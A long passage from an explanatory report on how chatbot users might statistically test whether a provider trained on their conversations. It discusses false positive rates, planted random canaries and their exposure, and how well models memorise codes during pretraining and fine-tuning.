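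FPR = (1 − π) × FPR without copies + π × FPR with copies

At the rates from the news experiment, if the training data contained near-copies of 5% of a user's chats, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 5.9%. This probably overstates the risk for a chat in a huge pretraining run. Liu and colleagues' test detected single articles almost perfectly, but if one exposure leaves only a faint trace in a huge run, one near-copy should too, although a popular prompt may have thousands of near-copies.

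An auditor could in principle correct for the copies by including them in the reference models' training data. When Liu and colleagues included only one of an article's eight near-copies, the false positive rate was still 70%, against a target of 5%. It was 19% with two copies and 6% with four. A chatbot user cannot know what other people pasted into their chats. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors in this position claim only that the model trained on something very similar to the text. That would not show that the provider broke its pledge, because the similar text may have come from a user who had never opted out.

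### The O'Reilly books

A widely reported accusation against OpenAI relied on a comparison with later texts. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) concluded that the company had probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. They gave the model a quiz in which each question named a book and its author, showed a passage of about 120 words alongside three paraphrases by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked which version was verbatim. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders and averaged the results for each book.

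The comparison was between 19 books from 2020 to 2022, which OpenAI could have used, and five books from 2024, after the model's October 2023 cutoff. The AUROC was 0.82 for paywalled passages.

GPT-4o picked the original passage 78% of the time even for the 2024 books, so it didn't need to have trained on a book to do well. The evidence is the gap between its scores on old and new books, but distribution shift could also produce such a gap. By the cutoff, tutorials and forum answers on the older books' subjects had been accumulating online for years, and some may have repeated the books' explanations. The same objection came up in the Harry Potter case. Das and colleagues did not test a book benchmark from the quiz's creators, but they expected it to have the same flaw as the benchmarks they did test.

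Rosenblat and colleagues were aware of the risk and used GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff, as a control. They reasoned that if the passage of time explained the gap, the smaller model should show it too, but its AUROC was only 0.56. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o Mini may be too small to have memorized the books. In that case, it may also be too small to have learned much more about the older subjects than the newer ones, so its result can't rule out the passage of time as the explanation.

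The comparison group also has only five books, all from 2024, so one unusual book could change the result considerably. The 95% confidence interval is 0.60 to 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.28 to 0.83 for GPT-4o Mini.

Freely available passages from the same books had an AUROC of only 0.64, which is some evidence against a pure time shift, because a change in subject matter over the years should have affected them too. But many of these passages were chapter openings, which Rosenblat and colleagues note are more formulaic, and the confidence interval is again very wide.

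OpenAI may well have trained on the books, all of which were in the pirate library LibGen. Rosenblat and colleagues call their finding preliminary and say that excerpts might instead have entered the training data through users' queries. If subscribers pasted passages into ChatGPT, the quiz may have detected training on conversations. An AUROC of 0.82 is not a false positive rate, though, and the study can't show how often the same quiz would produce such a score for a publisher whose books OpenAI had never used.

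### Can statistics supply the missing guarantee?

Several groups have replied with methods that guarantee a limit on false accusations under stated conditions. The most recent comes from Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published in November. The auditor combines several membership scores into one score per document and ranks it against the scores of n documents that were certainly not in the training data. The p-value is

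p = (1 + number of comparison documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

A chat that outscores all 99 comparison chats has a p-value of 0.01. For a whole chat history, the framework applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests. It flags suspicious chats while keeping the expected share of false accusations among them below a limit the auditor chose in advance.

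The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the scores of the user's untrained chats among the comparison scores wouldn't change the probabilities. An untrained chat would then be equally likely to land at any position in the ranking, so it would come first among 100 only 1% of the time. The model stays fixed, and the randomness comes from which texts the auditor draws. The guarantee therefore covers chats drawn at random from a pool, but not a particular chat that a user tests because the model's responses made them suspect it was trained on that chat. Such a chat could be the kind of oddity in Zhang and colleagues' two-valued example.

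Niu and colleagues also derive a limit on the error rate for when exchangeability holds only approximately. They measure the departure from exchangeability by δ, the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event involving the scores. The limit then rises from α to α + δ. If α is 1% and δ is 10%, the auditor can guarantee only that the FPR is at most 11%, though the real rate may be lower. The user can't calculate δ, because that would require knowing which chats the model wasn't trained on and how they score.

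A seemingly harmless mismatch between the comparison records and the tested records can push false accusations above the promised limit. In an experiment on medical questions and answers, Niu and colleagues aimed to keep false accusations below 10% of the records flagged as training data. The share rose above 10% when the comparison set contained more long answers and only a tenth of the tested records were in the training data. It stayed below 10% with better-matched comparison records.

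Earlier methods, including those in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), need a similar condition. Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept that proving training on a single text is intractable and offer guarantees for sets of texts instead. They suggest taking comparison texts from after the cutoff, which brings back the distribution shift that Das and colleagues measured. Newer chats are also less likely than older ones to have near-copies in the training data, so the two groups could score differently even if their style and subjects matched.

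Niu and colleagues' framework also needs token probabilities and some documents that the auditor knows were in the training data, and most chatbot users have neither. Even a user with full access to the probabilities would need suitable comparison texts, which are hard to find after the chats. A user who plans ahead can create them by preparing many interchangeable texts and sending one chosen at random. This method provides one of the few kinds of evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept as sound.

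## How does a planted random string give a test with a known false positive rate?

The flowerpot test has a known false positive rate because the user drew the number at random from 1 to 100. The other 99 numbers are ideal comparison texts because the user was equally likely to plant any of them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a general measurement on this idea in *The Secret Sharer*. They intended it for developers to check how readily their own models memorise rare secrets, but a user can also use it to test somebody else's model.

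### Rank and exposure

The tester starts with a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blank digits, and fills the blanks at random to make the canary. The decoys are the strings that the tester could have drawn but didn't. After training, the tester scores the canary and every decoy by the probability that the model gives each one. The canary's rank is the number of strings, including the canary itself, that are at least as probable as the canary.

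In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the canary was 281265017, and it ranked first out of a billion candidates. The next-ranked candidates were all slight variations on it, such as 281265117.

Ranking also removes the effect of how easy the sentence is to predict, since the candidates differ only in their random digits.

Exposure expresses the rank on a logarithmic scale. With N candidates,

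exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

Exposure rises by one each time the canary's rank halves, from 0 when the canary comes last to a maximum of log₂ N when it comes first. A canary the model has never seen ranks in the top half of the list half the time, so its median exposure is 1. A small positive exposure is therefore not evidence of training.

Carlini and colleagues also measured exposure in Google's Smart Compose, a commercial product that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the personal emails of millions of people. They inserted canaries of five or seven random words into the training data between one and 10,000 times. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, which puts a canary in roughly the top thousandth of the candidates. The researchers could insert canaries directly into the training data,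 whereas a chatbot user can only type one into a chat and hope that it ends up there.

### The ranking lemma

A lemma from Zhang and colleagues turns a rank into a false positive rate. Suppose someone draws a code uniformly at random from N candidates, and the draw does not influence the provider's dataset or the model's training. Then the chance that the code ranks k or better is at most k/N.

To see why, suppose the model is finished and its ranking of all N candidates is fixed. At most k candidates can have rank k or better. The draw was equally likely to pick any candidate, so the chance that it picked one of these is at most k/N. The draw actually came before training, but the order doesn't matter if the code had no effect on the model. The argument works for any finished model, so nobody has to know how the provider trained it.

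For a four-digit code there are 10,000 candidates, and the numbers are as follows.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure | False positive rate of a test that accepts this rank or better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 9.97 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The last column equals 2 to the power of minus the exposure, so each extra unit of exposure halves the false positive rate. The tester has to choose the threshold before seeing the result. Ties must count against the canary, as they do in the definition of rank above. If a hundred codes share the highest probability, each has rank 100. Ranking them all first would give a false positive rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

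Unlike with ordinary text, the error rate here can be known, because the chance comes from the user's draw instead of the provider's training. A model may well assign a high probability to 1234, which appears in many lists of bad passwords. The user will get a false alarm if the draw produces 1234, but the chance of that is only 1 in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues also apply the ranking test to their own difficult example, the text whose loss jumps between 0 and 1 from one training run to the next, and the false positive rate is exactly k/N.

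A cautious user can remove codes like 1234 from the list, as long as they do so before the draw and take the decoys from the same shortened list.

Near-copies do much less harm here as well. Thousands of other users may have typed sentences about locker codes, and a model trained on them would predict the user's sentence more easily, but it would also predict the same sentence with a decoy in it more easily. Some of those sentences may even contain the user's code by coincidence, but the lemma still holds because a decoy was just as likely to match.

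The lemma also lets the tester use almost any score, although neither paper discusses this at length. The score could be the difference between a code's log-probability under the provider's new model and under an older reference model, which would cancel out a preference for 1234 that both models share. An unsuitable reference model could cause false accusations in a test on ordinary text, but in a canary test it can only make training harder to detect, as long as the tester fixes the scoring rule in advance and applies it to every candidate alike.

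There are a billion possible nine-digit codes, too many to score through a commercial interface. The tester can instead draw a random sample of decoys, count how many score at least as high as the canary, and calculate a p-value with the formula Niu and colleagues used for ordinary documents. They had to assume exchangeability, but choosing the code at random guarantees it. Reaching a p-value of 1 in 10,000 takes 9,999 decoys.

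Carlini and colleagues describe a shortcut that fits a smooth curve to the decoys' scores and uses it to estimate how unlikely the canary's score is. The curve matched their data very closely, but it is a poor substitute for counting when making an accusation. It estimates how often a code the model never trained on would score that high by extrapolating to a range with no observations, and the provider could reasonably dispute the curve's shape there.

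### A procedure for a chatbot user

Zhang and colleagues have publishers in mind, such as a news site that hides a random string in the code of a web page, where a program collecting training data would pick it up but a reader wouldn't see it. They give no procedure for private chats, so the following one is an inference from the conditions of the lemma.

The user first writes a sentence with blanks in it, such as "my locker code at the climbing gym is" followed by four blank digits, and lists the codes that could fill them. A cryptographic random number generator then picks one code from the list. People are bad at picking randomly because they choose birthdays and avoid repeated digits. Asking a chatbot for a random code is worse, since chatbots also produce some numbers more often than others, and the provider's next model may well share the same bias.

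Before planting the code, the user should commit to it in public. They can do this by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Publishing the code itself would spoil the test, because the provider could then pick it up from the web. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. The file should contain the code, the exact sentence, the candidate list, the models to be tested, the scoring rule and the threshold. It also needs a long random string, because otherwise anyone who guessed the rest of the file could try all 10,000 codes and see which one produced the published hash.

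A hash proves when the user fixed the code, but not that the user drew it at random. A dishonest user could pick a code to which the current model already assigns a higher probability than other codes, and then commit to it.

One remedy is to make the code depend partly on numbers the user can't control. The user publishes the hash of a secret phrase, waits for the next national lottery draw, and computes the code from the phrase and the winning numbers. The provider can't work out the code without the phrase, and the user had to choose the phrase before knowing the winning numbers. A user could still prepare a hundred phrases and reveal only the one that gave a hit, so the number of phrases must be public from the start.

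Next, the user types the sentence into an ordinary conversation in an account that the pledge covers, and saves a dated record of the training setting. The code should exist nowhere else online. A positive result shows that information about the draw reached the model, but the user still has to show that it came from the chat. Showing this is much harder if the code also appeared in an email or a shared document, especially if the provider also runs those services.

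The user then waits for a model that could have trained on the conversation. The release date doesn't settle this, because a model released a month after planting may have finished training long before, and the official cut-off date isn't reliable either. A low rank on a model trained too early is not evidence either way. A sensible user might therefore choose in advance to test the next three major releases. If the user allows a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 3 in 1,000.

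### When the code reaches the model without training

Many chatbots have a memory feature, which keeps notes on earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input in later ones. If the notes include the climbing gym locker code, the chatbot can reproduce it exactly without any training on the conversation. The lemma doesn't cover this case because it requires the model being tested to be independent of the random draw, and a model with the code in its input depends on that draw.

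The audit design in *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) depends on this kind of retrieval. The auditor uploads a document containing a hidden marker to an account, then words a question so that the service fetches the document and gives it to the model. The design requires this to work within the auditor's own account, but doesn't require that other users' questions could fetch the document. The account that holds the canary is therefore the wrong place to run a ranking test.

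The user should therefore score the codes from an account that has never contained the canary, with memory, personalisation and web search turned off. An API key from a separate account is probably better than the app, because the user can see more of what goes into each request. A second account in the same company workspace might still have access to the canary through shared files or projects. These rules follow from the requirement that the code reach the model only through training, though no source sets them out for canary tests.

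In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI had to separate the same two explanations when they fine-tuned models on emails containing four-digit codes. A model could produce the right code because it had learned it in training or because the code was in the prompt. To tell these apart, they removed the code from the prompt, or replaced it with a different one and left everything else the same.

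A user can't inspect everything a chat service adds to a prompt, but can check for leaks by planting a second canary in the same way and immediately running the whole test for it on a model that is already available. The check needs a separate canary because testing a code sends it to the provider. The existing model can't have trained on the new code, so a very high rank would point to memory, search or some other leak. This is also an inference, and it could be wrong because a provider can change a service without changing the model's name.

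If the user keeps asking the chatbot whether the locker code is 7304, each question starts a new conversation that contains the code. If the provider trains on some of these conversations, a later model may prefer 7304 because of these questions alone. The user can prevent this by sending the canary and all the decoys equally often and in identical wording, so that the questions don't reveal which one was planted. But a later model may then have trained on the decoys too, which makes the canary harder to pick out. It is better to use each canary once and plant a separate one for each model on the list.

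The provider can also see the questions, and thousands of nearly identical prompts about locker codes are easy to notice. A provider could hide a violation by blocking the prompts or altering the replies. This would not increase the number of false accusations unless the provider knew which code was the canary.

### Scoring when the interface shows log-probabilities

The tester scores a code by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Schwarzschild and colleagues put commas between the digits, as in "2,8,9,3", so that each code had four digit tokens to compare. They scored all 10,000 codes this way.

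Outsiders can rarely get log-probabilities for text they choose, but some interfaces give them for the tokens the model writes and for the most likely alternatives at each position. That would be enough to test a four-digit code. The user gives the model the sentence, asks for only the first digit, and records the log-probabilities of all ten digits. The user then supplies each possible first digit and asks for the second, and continues this way through the fourth. This takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 requests, and the score for each code is the sum of its four log-probabilities. The requests are the same whichever code was planted, so they don't reveal it. This is a calculation, not a published method, and it works only if the list of alternatives is long enough to include all ten digits.

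Providers have been withdrawing this access from their newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it, so they may still return log-probabilities. A user could test one of those, but the result would apply only to that model, and the provider may have trained Astra on different conversations.

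Such requests may not work reliably even on OpenAI models that accept them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users reported getting log-probabilities from several GPT-5 models with reasoning off, but some got server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives per token.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash no longer returned them. Someone replied that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models.

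xAI, which makes the Grok models, has done the same. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, grok-4.20 and newer models silently ignore the request. Older ones could list at most eight alternatives per token, which is two short of the ten digits. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude, and it too ignores requests for log-probabilities. That page doesn't cover Anthropic's main interface. For the strongest models, then, a user should expect to work from text alone.

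### Scoring from text alone

The obvious text-only test is to give the model the opening of the sentence many times and count how often it completes it with the canary. No source works out how many replies this takes for a canary, but the arithmetic is the same as in *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for catching providers that don't run their models as promised. If each reply has a chance q of containing the code, the number of replies needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

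log 0.05 / log(1 − q)

which is close to 3/q. At a chance of 1% per reply the user needs about 300 replies, and at 0.1% about 3,000.

Seeing a four-digit code once proves very little. If a model without training on the canary would write each of the 10,000 codes equally often, and training has raised the canary's chance tenfold, to 0.1%, the user can expect to see it about three times in 3,000 replies. But around 36 of the decoys will also turn up three times or more by luck, so a canary that appears three times would rank about 37th and have a false positive rate of 0.37%, which is still respectable evidence. Real models write some codes, such as 1234, more often than others, and these would fill the top of the list and push the canary further down. The user could compare the counts with those from an older model, but that would mean collecting thousands more replies.

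With a longer code, a single match can be conclusive. If each reply gives one code, 3,000 replies can contain at most 3,000 different codes. A twelve-digit code has a trillion possible values, so the chance that a model with no information about the draw produces the right one is at most 3,000 in a trillion, or three in a billion. Zhang and colleagues give a similar bound for attempts to extract a text from a model, dividing the number of prompts by the number of plausible outputs. Their bound requires assuming that those outputs are about equally likely, an assumption that isn't needed when the code is drawn at random.

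It is hard to get the model to write twelve correct digits. If training made the code a million times more likely, its chance would rise from one in a trillion to one in a million. The canary would then probably rank far ahead of the decoys by log-probability, but a user who sees only text would need about three million replies for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one reply per request, so this would take about three million requests.

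A code that ranks first may still not appear in the model's output, so Schwarzschild and colleagues measured recovery separately. In Carlini and colleagues' experiment with the billion candidates, the top-ranked code began with 2, but the most likely first digit was 0. Always choosing the most likely next digit would therefore have produced the wrong first digit.

A multiple-choice test takes far fewer queries. The user lists the canary and 99 decoys in random order and asks which code belongs in the sentence. If the model has no information about the draw, it picks the canary with probability 1 in 100, so a test based on a single reply has a false positive rate of 1%. Repeating the question with the list reshuffled would average out any preference for the first or last item. The guarantee again follows from the lemma. However, the test may not detect anything, since Janicki and colleagues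 got results no better than chance when they asked models to pick out original texts in a similar way.

Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks in place of a random string of digits. An author uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too, and the author can calculate how likely that preference is to arise by chance. The evidence is spread over ordinary sentences, so nobody has to get the model to reproduce a planted string. But they cite detection when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, and no single user writes close to that share of a provider's training data.

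### Random strings in old conversations

This test can work on last year's conversations only if they already contained something random. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, noticed that a lot of ordinary text contains random strings. Programmers paste in hashes, and other people paste shortened web links or cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Each of these follows a known format and is otherwise effectively random, so a tester can generate as many decoys as needed afterward and treat the original as if it had been planted as a canary.

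Rossi and colleagues took 100 such identifiers from each collection of text and generated 127 decoys for each one. They calculated several membership scores for every string and trained a classifier to combine them. If the model has not trained on the collection, each original is equally likely to hold any rank among the 128 strings in its group. A standard statistical test checks whether the 100 originals' ranks are spread evenly.

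They tried this on three Pythia models and OLMo 7B. The test detected every collection in the training data, with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0031. For text the models had not trained on, p-values ranged from 0.066 to 0.96, so there were no false positives at the 0.01 threshold. The test used 100 identifiers per collection, compared with the 1,000 passages Maini and colleagues used, and it needed no unpublished drafts. But any single identifier gave only weak evidence. For Pythia 12B, the plain loss score separated originals from decoys with an AUROC of 0.72 on GitHub code but only 0.50 on Stack Exchange posts.

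The decoys must match the original string's format exactly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated decoys with the wrong mix of capital and small letters, the test gave false positives, because a model can distinguish the two styles without having been trained on either string. Identifiers that are only partly random can cause the same problem. An order number may begin with the date, and a bank account number contains check digits determined by its other digits. Decoys must keep those parts unchanged and redraw only the random ones.

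Rossi and colleagues also apply the idea to text without hashes. They made decoys from school maths problems by replacing the numbers with other plausible ones. After they fine-tuned a Pythia model on 100 of the original problems, the test detected them with a p-value of about 0.0000016. This version loses part of the guarantee because people who write maths problems don't choose the numbers at random. A model might prefer 48 clips to 46 simply because 48 is the kind of number such problems contain.

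For a chatbot user, the identifier must also have been private. A software developer's old chats may contain many hashes that identify versions of a program, but if the program is on GitHub, the model may have learned the hashes from there. A hash of an unpublished file, or a link that the user created and never shared, would be much better evidence. The user should decide which kinds of identifier to include before scoring any, then include every one that qualifies. If the user kept only the few that seem to have been in the training data, the test would no longer have a known false positive rate. Both precautions are inferences, since Rossi and colleagues tested only open models whose training data they could check.

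The method's membership scores also rely on token probabilities, so it can't be used on most current commercial models. A user who sees only text would need the model to reproduce all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash, or at least pick the hash out of a list.

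## Would a model memorise a string from a few conversations?

The random draw fixes the false positive rate of a canary test, but the test can detect training only if the model memorises the code. A user can repeat the code in several chats, but whether that is enough depends on how much other text the model trains on and what it has to predict during training.

### How much repetition pretraining needs

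*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether artificial passages, or "traps", inserted into books could reveal that a model had trained on them. The traps went into public-domain books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights that trained on 3 trillion tokens. Each of these books contained one trap, repeated up to 1,000 times, and the model trained on everything twice. The researchers then used a reference model to compare the traps with similar passages they had left out. The AUROC for distinguishing the two was as follows:

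| Length of the trap | 1 copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Short traps repeated 100 times were practically undetectable. Even an AUROC of 0.748 means that a passage the model never saw would outscore a trap about a quarter of the time, whereas in the flowerpot test the planted number must outscore all 99 others. A thousand copies of a 100-token passage also add up to 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. Unusual wording made traps somewhat easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUROC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable passages to about 0.8 for the most surprising.

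In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) ran a canary test with decoys, but put the same canary, a random 80-character string, in 256 documents. They varied the amount of other training data, up to 12 billion tokens. As the data grew, the signal weakened in a model with 70 million weights but hardly changed in one with 410 million.

They also tested a much larger model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights and mostly public training data. That data includes hashes that people pasted into Stack Exchange posts. The test reliably detected hashes that occurred more than about 90 times, and it detected a few 128-character hashes that occurred only 12 times. Two hashes were only weakly detectable even though they occurred many times, because the repeats were in the same document and so fewer training updates included them. Repeating a code across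 separate chats should therefore work better than repeating it within one chat.

BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per weight and CroissantLLM on about 2,300, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Commercial providers rarely publish a model's number of training tokens or weights, so users can't tell which of the two their chatbot resembles.

More recent pretraining experiments confirm that a few repetitions help only moderately. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments in the same training run, including one on canaries. Canaries made of rare tokens left the strongest trace, and those made of random tokens left the weakest. Showing the model a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once only doubled the measured risk. Banaei and colleagues found a much larger effect of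 repetition, but they repeated whole documents and had a twin model for comparison.

### How much fine-tuning retains

Fine-tuning usually involves far less data than pretraining, so each example has more influence. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang et al., 2025) showed that a model can retain a well-chosen canary after seeing it about once. Each canary was an ordinary piece of text followed by a one-token secret. In tests on a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, the earlier method of using a random token as the secret gave a true positive rate of 4.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, while the paper's own designs gave 49.6%.

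Those designs used tokens that were rare in the training data, pairs of tokens that seldom occur together, or tokens to which the model assigned a low probability. The most consistent results came from tokens that appeared nowhere else in training, but only the developer can add new tokens to a model's vocabulary. Longer secrets also helped. In the smallest GPT-2 model, lengthening the secret from one random token to eight raised the detection rate from 4.4% to 24.8%.

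*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, June 2026) compared six kinds of canary on a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. The model was fine-tuned on the Enron emails with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. The easiest canaries to detect were emails that another copy of the model had written at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. At the highest temperatures, these emails begin like office emails and soon turn into nonsense in several languages. Emails built from a template with a random name, address and phone number, which are the closest to what a chatbot user might plant, were harder to detect.

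Strings of uniformly random tokens were hard to detect with fewer than 30 repetitions. LoRA's limited capacity seems to be the reason, since the smaller Gemma 3 1B memorised even random strings after 10 repetitions when the researchers trained all its weights.

These results are compatible with the uniform draw that gives the test its known false positive rate, because the draw only has to be uniform over the list of candidates, and the candidates can be as odd as the user likes. A user could list 10,000 pairs of rare words and draw one pair, or have a model write 1,000 strange emails and send one of them, picked at random. The unsent candidates would serve as decoys. This is an inference from the ranking lemma, and a provider's quality filter may remove very strange text.

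Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns a four-digit code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. For 64 of the questions, they invented a customer name and a reference code, and the model had to include both in its reply. They replaced the code with "[redacted]" in the input, so the model could get it right only by remembering which code belonged to which customer.

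In a run without canaries, the median exposure was 0.98, as expected by chance. When each canary appeared four times among about 10,000 training examples, the median was 3.95, or roughly rank 650 out of 10,000. Eight appearances raised it to 8.90, or about rank 21, and 16 raised it to the maximum of 13.29.

A provider's fine-tuning dataset may be far larger than 10,000 examples, so these counts are probably optimistic for a user. They also depend on things a user can't control or find out, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. With a constant learning rate, eight appearances in the first fifth of training gave a median exposure of 3.68, and eight in the last fifth gave 13.29. When the learning rate fell towards zero during training, early appearances gave the higher median exposure, 8.76 compared with 1.32 for late ones.

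A canary that appeared four times reached the maximum, instead of 3.95, when other canaries in the same run appeared 16, 32 or 64 times. The reason is unclear, because those runs also contained about seven times as many canary examples in total.

A small trial with another model, Qwen3-4B, suggests that thousands of users who each planted a code in the same format wouldn't help one another in this way. The median exposure was 1.91 without other canaries. It rose to 7.21 when Schwarzschild and colleagues added 64 others that appeared eight times each, but fell to 1.16 when they added 512 others that appeared once each. They ran this comparison only once, so it is weak evidence.

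### When the code is already in the question

In these fine-tuning experiments, the model had to produce a secret that did not appear earlier in the text. In a chat, the user normally states the secret before the model repeats it. For example, the user types "my locker code at the climbing gym is 7304", and the chatbot replies that it will remember 7304.

The difference matters because supervised fine-tuning usually scores only the reply. If x is everything before the reply, including the user's message, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the reply, training tries to reduce

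loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum includes terms for the 7304 in the reply, but not for the 7304 that the user typed. To predict the number in the reply, the model only has to copy it from the user's message.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by training models on the same canaries with the code visible in the input. The reply contained the code in both versions, and they always hid the code from the input when they measured exposure after training.

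| Model and task | Median exposure, code visible in training | Median exposure, code hidden in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, questions to a bank | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 after 16 |
| Qwen3-14B, questions about financial reports | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 after 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, codes in screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 after 4 |

The values in the last column are the highest possible. The maximum is higher for the screenshots because the researchers ranked each code among 20,000 candidates instead of 10,000. The values in the middle column are close to chance level. Qwen3-14B had written each code 512 times in its training replies but still couldn't distinguish the code from the decoys once the researchers removed it from the input.

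The models had learned to copy. When the researchers put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B reproduced the new code every time.

A rough calculation suggests why a model memorises so little of a code it can copy. If the code is already in the context and the model gives the correct next digit a probability of 99%, the loss on that digit is only 0.01. If the code is not in the context and the model gives each digit 10%, the loss is 2.3. The push towards the correct digit is proportional to how far its probability falls short of 100%, so it is about 90 times as strong in the second case. Training can also reduce the loss in the first case by making the model copy more reliably, without linking the code to the climbing gym.

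This implies that typing a code into a chat and having the chatbot echo it is close to the worst way for a user to plant a canary, at least if the provider uses the chat for supervised fine-tuning. Asking the chatbot to repeat the code ten times would not help, because every repetition comes after the user's message, which already contains the code. A negative result would then be almost no evidence about whether the provider had trained on the conversation. This is an inference, since Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow tasks instead of ordinary chats. But the gap between visible and hidden codes was large in every family of models they tried, and a general chatbot can certainly copy four digits.

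### When the reply never mentions the code

The chatbot may instead answer "Enjoy your climb!", in which case the code appears only in the input. Training can still leave some trace of the code, because each update changes how the model processes the input it uses to predict the reply. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) looked for such traces of patients' names. The researchers fine-tuned several models to write follow-up plans from about 26,000 German hospital discharge summaries. The names appeared only in the summaries. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it continued with that name.

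Llama 3.2 1B got only one name right before fine-tuning and one after it. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, the number of correct answers rose from 25 to 91, but these covered only 15 different names both times. With this hint, the larger Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83 correct answers to 48. The fine-tuned 1B model did give the names a higher probability than before. It may have memorised them, or it may only have learned that a surname usually comes at that point in a German hospital report. Comparing the real names with decoy names could separate these two explanations, but comparing the model with its version before fine-tuning can't.

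Repetition did not help much either. How often a name occurred in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that a model mainly retains names that are useful for its task. If they are right, a model would be unlikely to retain a locker code that has no bearing on the reply. Most of their models were also trained on the data 10 to 25 times over, which is probably more passes than a provider would make over one user's chat.

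### When training scores every token

These difficulties largely disappear if the provider trains on the whole conversation as plain text, as in pretraining. The model then has to predict 7304 when the user first types it, from only the words before it. It can still predict the chatbot's echo by copying, but this no longer matters because predicting the first mention already trains the model to link the number to the climbing gym.

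In a direct comparison, however, scoring every token made canaries harder to detect. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on canaries with one random token as the secret. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 42% of the canaries when training scored only the secret, and 1% when it scored the whole text. For canaries made of new tokens, the detection rate fell from 65% to 33%. The text before the secret never revealed it, so the experiment is similar to the hidden codes in the OpenAI study and doesn't show what happens when a reply only copies earlier text.

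Part of the drop probably comes from how they measured the trace. For the models trained on every token, they averaged the loss over the whole text, which dilutes the signal from one secret token with noise from many ordinary ones. A user who ranks only the code, given the sentence before it, avoids that noise. But a provider that trains on whole conversations probably does so in a large run, where Meeus and colleagues needed 1,000 copies of a long passage for moderate detection. The code a user typed may therefore be left out of the loss in a small fine-tuning run, or included in a large run that retains little of it.

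### Getting the code into the reply

A user could try to arrange the chat so that the code first appears in the chatbot's reply. No source tests this for chat users, so the following is inference. Any such method has to make the model memorise the code, and every possible code must still be equally likely to be drawn.

A user could type the code in binary and ask the chatbot to convert it. The draw stays uniform, because the user still picks the code at random and each code has exactly one binary form. How much the model would memorise is less certain. In a task about rewriting emails, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes given in binary usually had an exposure between those of visible and hidden codes. After 64 appearances, though, the models trained on binary codes could not write any of the codes without the binary version, while those trained on hidden codes wrote all 64 codes.

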